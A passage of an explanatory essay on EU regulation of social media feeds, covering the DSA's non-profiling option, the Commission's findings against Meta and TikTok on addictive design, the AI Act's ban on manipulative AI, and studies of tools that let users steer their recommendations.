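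An appeal court upheld the ruling in March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The order covers only the Netherlands, so Instagram has to remember Ana's choice if she lives in Amsterdam but might not remember it if she lives in Antwerp.

The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for independent audits, but these can miss such problems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that the accounting firm EY inspected Facebook and Instagram and found the option "directly and easily accessible", whereas the Dutch court found that it was not. EY's reports on the two platforms were nearly identical. For YouTube, EY says it also compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. That is a better test, but it doesn't show whether ordinary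 users can find or understand the setting. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites other early audits that found limited implementation of the user-choice rules.

### Why a default doesn't reveal a preference

It is unclear how many people use these options. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to a feed without profiling. This suggests that the Commission, the law's main enforcer, didn't have good figures either.

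Before the X trial by Gauthier and colleagues began, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. This is only a rough guide, because the participants were paid volunteers and the share among all users may differ. It also doesn't show that three-quarters of people prefer the algorithm, since some may have kept the default without knowing there was an alternative.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 users prefer the algorithmic feed and 40 the chronological one, but only a quarter of those who dislike the default ever change it. If the algorithmic feed is the default, 90 people will use it. If the chronological feed is the default, only 15 people with the same preferences will use the algorithmic one. In the X trial, 24% used the chronological feed. If only half of the people who preferred it switched to it, then 48% preferred it.

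Opinion polls have the opposite weakness, because people can say yes without giving anything up. The campaign group People v. Big Tech published *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off* three weeks before the 2024 European elections. The poll also found that 55% were uncomfortable with "behavioural profiling", a phrase that probably sounds worse to most people than "recommendations". Some of the 61% might miss the recommendations once they were gone. A platform could learn more by making new users choose between a feed with profiling and one without, with neither preselected, and asking them again after they had tried both.

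Confusing design makes choices even harder to interpret. EDRi argues that it harms vulnerable people disproportionately, citing a European Commission study in which they made inconsistent choices 50.89% of the time with such designs, compared with 47.24% for average users. The high rate among average users is more striking than the gap, which is under four percentage points.

### Changing the feed for everybody

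If most people keep the default, changing it should affect far more of them than adding another option. Before the DSA became law, Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, described legislation as arranging the choices of the companies that build feeds, much as a feed arranges the choices of its users. Hildebrandt expected EU law to give those companies reasons to stop shaping people's preferences for profit.

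The European Commission is trying to change two of the largest feeds, Instagram and Facebook. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to reduce them effectively. On 10 July 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had done neither properly. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission says that constantly showing people new content shifts the brain into "autopilot mode" and contributes to compulsive use.

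The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommender system less "engagement-oriented". Users could still turn autoplay and infinite scroll back on. Changing the recommender would change the system's objective, which Ana can't do through any setting on her phone.

Meta already offers tools for limiting time, but the Commission considers them too easy to dismiss. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues somewhat supports this view, because its time limits worked and people usually couldn't override them immediately. It didn't test autoplay or infinite scroll, though, so it can't show how much either contributes to overuse.

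Meta disagreed with the findings and said they didn't accurately reflect the steps it had taken to protect teenagers, according to a CNBC report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission issues preliminary finding* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the decision has a contestable legal basis and makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. Articles 34 and 35 don't mention autoplay or infinite scroll, so the Commission has to show that these features create a serious risk and that Meta's measures are inadequate.

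Meta can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission doesn't seem to have reached a final decision by early December. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes commitments on reports and complaints, not addictive design.

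TikTok's case began earlier and has grown. In February 2026, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, so a fine of 6% could come to about $11 billion.

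The European Commission then issued preliminary findings on the protection of children in July and on the For You feed's recommendations on 6 November. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The trials of political videos don't show whether this is harmful, because they measured opinions rather than mental health.

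Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's software tries to limit such repetition by spreading out videos that are acceptable one at a time but might do harm in a series. TikTok rates the remaining risk as "medium", partly on the basis of how many rule-breaking videos it removes. But that count doesn't measure how often someone sees a fifth permitted video about dieting, and TikTok doesn't say in its report how much repetition it allows.

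This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok under the DSA, and none has yet had far-reaching consequences for the company, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The centre argues that the Commission could already intervene. Regulators have described in some detail what they want from Meta and TikTok, but so far only the Dutch court has made one of them change a feed.

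Isola also mentions a planned EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, which may require companies to let people turn off autoplay and infinite scroll. A proposal in Australia would let people opt out of algorithms. An opt-out leaves the algorithm as the default, so the proposal's effect would depend on how many people found and used the setting.

### The ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act goes further than the DSA in one respect, because Article 5 bans some systems outright. It covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique:

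- appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision
- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

Article 5 separately bans AI that distorts people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.

Ana's hour on the video app would probably fall outside both bans. She might well have gone to bed earlier with a different feed, but the app didn't deceive her, and one tired morning is hardly significant harm. Harm to a group also counts, so a regulator might try to add up many people's lost sleep, but it would still have to show that the company used a forbidden technique.

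Maurin Hakala, in *Social media dependency with the precision of an algorithm*, argues that Article 5 therefore misses ordinary profiling. On this view, the Act treats vulnerability as narrow and fixed, and overlooks people who depend on an app through habit and social pressure. Ana belongs to none of the groups that Article 5 protects, but an app may keep her watching after a night shift as easily as it would someone who does.

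That criticism of the categories seems right. Maurin Hakala's larger case is weaker because it relies on the idea that personal data lets companies influence people with great precision. The largest political experiment found that such data added very little. A ban wide enough to cover ordinary profiling would also apply to a music app that recommends songs people like. The DSA's duties to assess and reduce risks are probably a better way to deal with feeds that do a little harm to many people.

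The paper proposes fuller disclosure and explanations that ordinary users can understand. This would help someone who doesn't know why they are seeing an advertisement, but it would do less for Ana, who already knows why the next video starts.

### Telling the feed what you want

Switching off profiling also means losing recommendations that people like. Ana might prefer to keep the cooking videos and see fewer posts about work. Most platforms have buttons for this, such as "not interested", but they don't always do what people expect. TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos after someone presses the button, according to Loupia (2026), *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*. Even when a button works, its effect is hard to see, and users have to express a general aim by judging one video at a time.

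Bluesky lets people build their own feeds, and tens of thousands now exist. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that many people who want such a feed struggle to describe it. Someone might ask for "funny posts about nursing" without considering whether they want jokes about patients. The researchers therefore built a tool that uses a language model to interview people about what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and what makes a post welcome or unwelcome. The tool also suggests cases they may not have thought of.

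In the test, 400 people first wrote a description of the feed they wanted. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be interviewed or to revise the description themselves using similar written instructions. Software used each description to filter and rank real Bluesky posts. Of those who were interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the first one and 23% were neutral. In the other group, preferences were split almost evenly, so the benefit seems to have come from the interview rather than just from a second attempt.

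This is good evidence that questions help people say what they want. But the comparison was with each person's own first attempt, not with a feed like X's, so it can't show that Ana would choose the interview feed over For You or still be using it a month later.

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension of the same name that shows prompts while people scroll YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users describe in words what they want to see more of or avoid. When it is unclear whether a video fits, the extension asks them. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest avoiding games. It inserts and removes videos itself, and simulates viewing so that YouTube's recommender learns the user's stated preferences.

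Fifteen people used either Compass or a version without the prompts for ten days:

| Measure | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined their preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

One refinement among seven people would produce an average of 0.14. People without prompts could also tell the extension to retrain YouTube's recommender, but they did so less than twice on average. They had agreed to test a tool for controlling their feeds and still hardly used it, which suggests that a control hidden in a menu will do very little for anyone else.

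Fifteen people are too few to give reliable percentages. Barua and colleagues also attribute much of the improvement to the behaviour that Compass simulated automatically. The extension has to simulate someone watching certain videos because YouTube's recommender learns mainly from what people do. Ana wouldn't need the extension if YouTube let her state her aim and acted on it.

### What 47 people asked for

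Pop Stefanija and Pierson (2023), in *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, asked people who had seen their own data what control they would want. In 2020, 47 master's students each used their right of access under the GDPR to request their records from one of eight platforms, including Facebook, Netflix and TikTok. About 77% had never made such a request. Over three months, they kept diaries about what they received and listed what they would need to have more agency.

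The researchers sorted 159 of these requests into three groups: seeing information, understanding it and acting on it. Many students had received raw files or legal language they found hard to interpret, and 68% wanted to know how the platform made automated decisions. The most common request about data was to be able to delete it, including what the platform had inferred from it. Students mainly wanted to influence the algorithms' output by stating their preferences themselves, and some also wanted to be able to reverse a decision.

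The students were taking a course on data and privacy and were asked to make requests for the diary, so the study can't show how many people would use these controls. It is more useful as a test of what the law provides. The right of access gave the students their records, but not an explanation they could understand. Article 27 has since added a general description of how each system works, but that still wouldn't explain why a particular post reached Ana.

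### What stays with the company

Article 38 lets Ana stop a very large platform from using her profile to rank her feed. It doesn't stop the company from recording what she does, which is a matter for data protection law. It also doesn't remove the accounts she followed because of the algorithm.

Steering could give users more of what they would choose on reflection, especially if the app asked them what they wanted at the right moment. But the company would decide when to ask, how much weight to give their answers relative to their behaviour, and whether to keep the feature. Researchers can let users steer without the company's help through an extension like Compass, though it may stop working if YouTube changes its page.

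If an app asked Ana why she wants to read less about work, it could use her answer to improve her feed, or to pick a better time to show her ads about changing careers.
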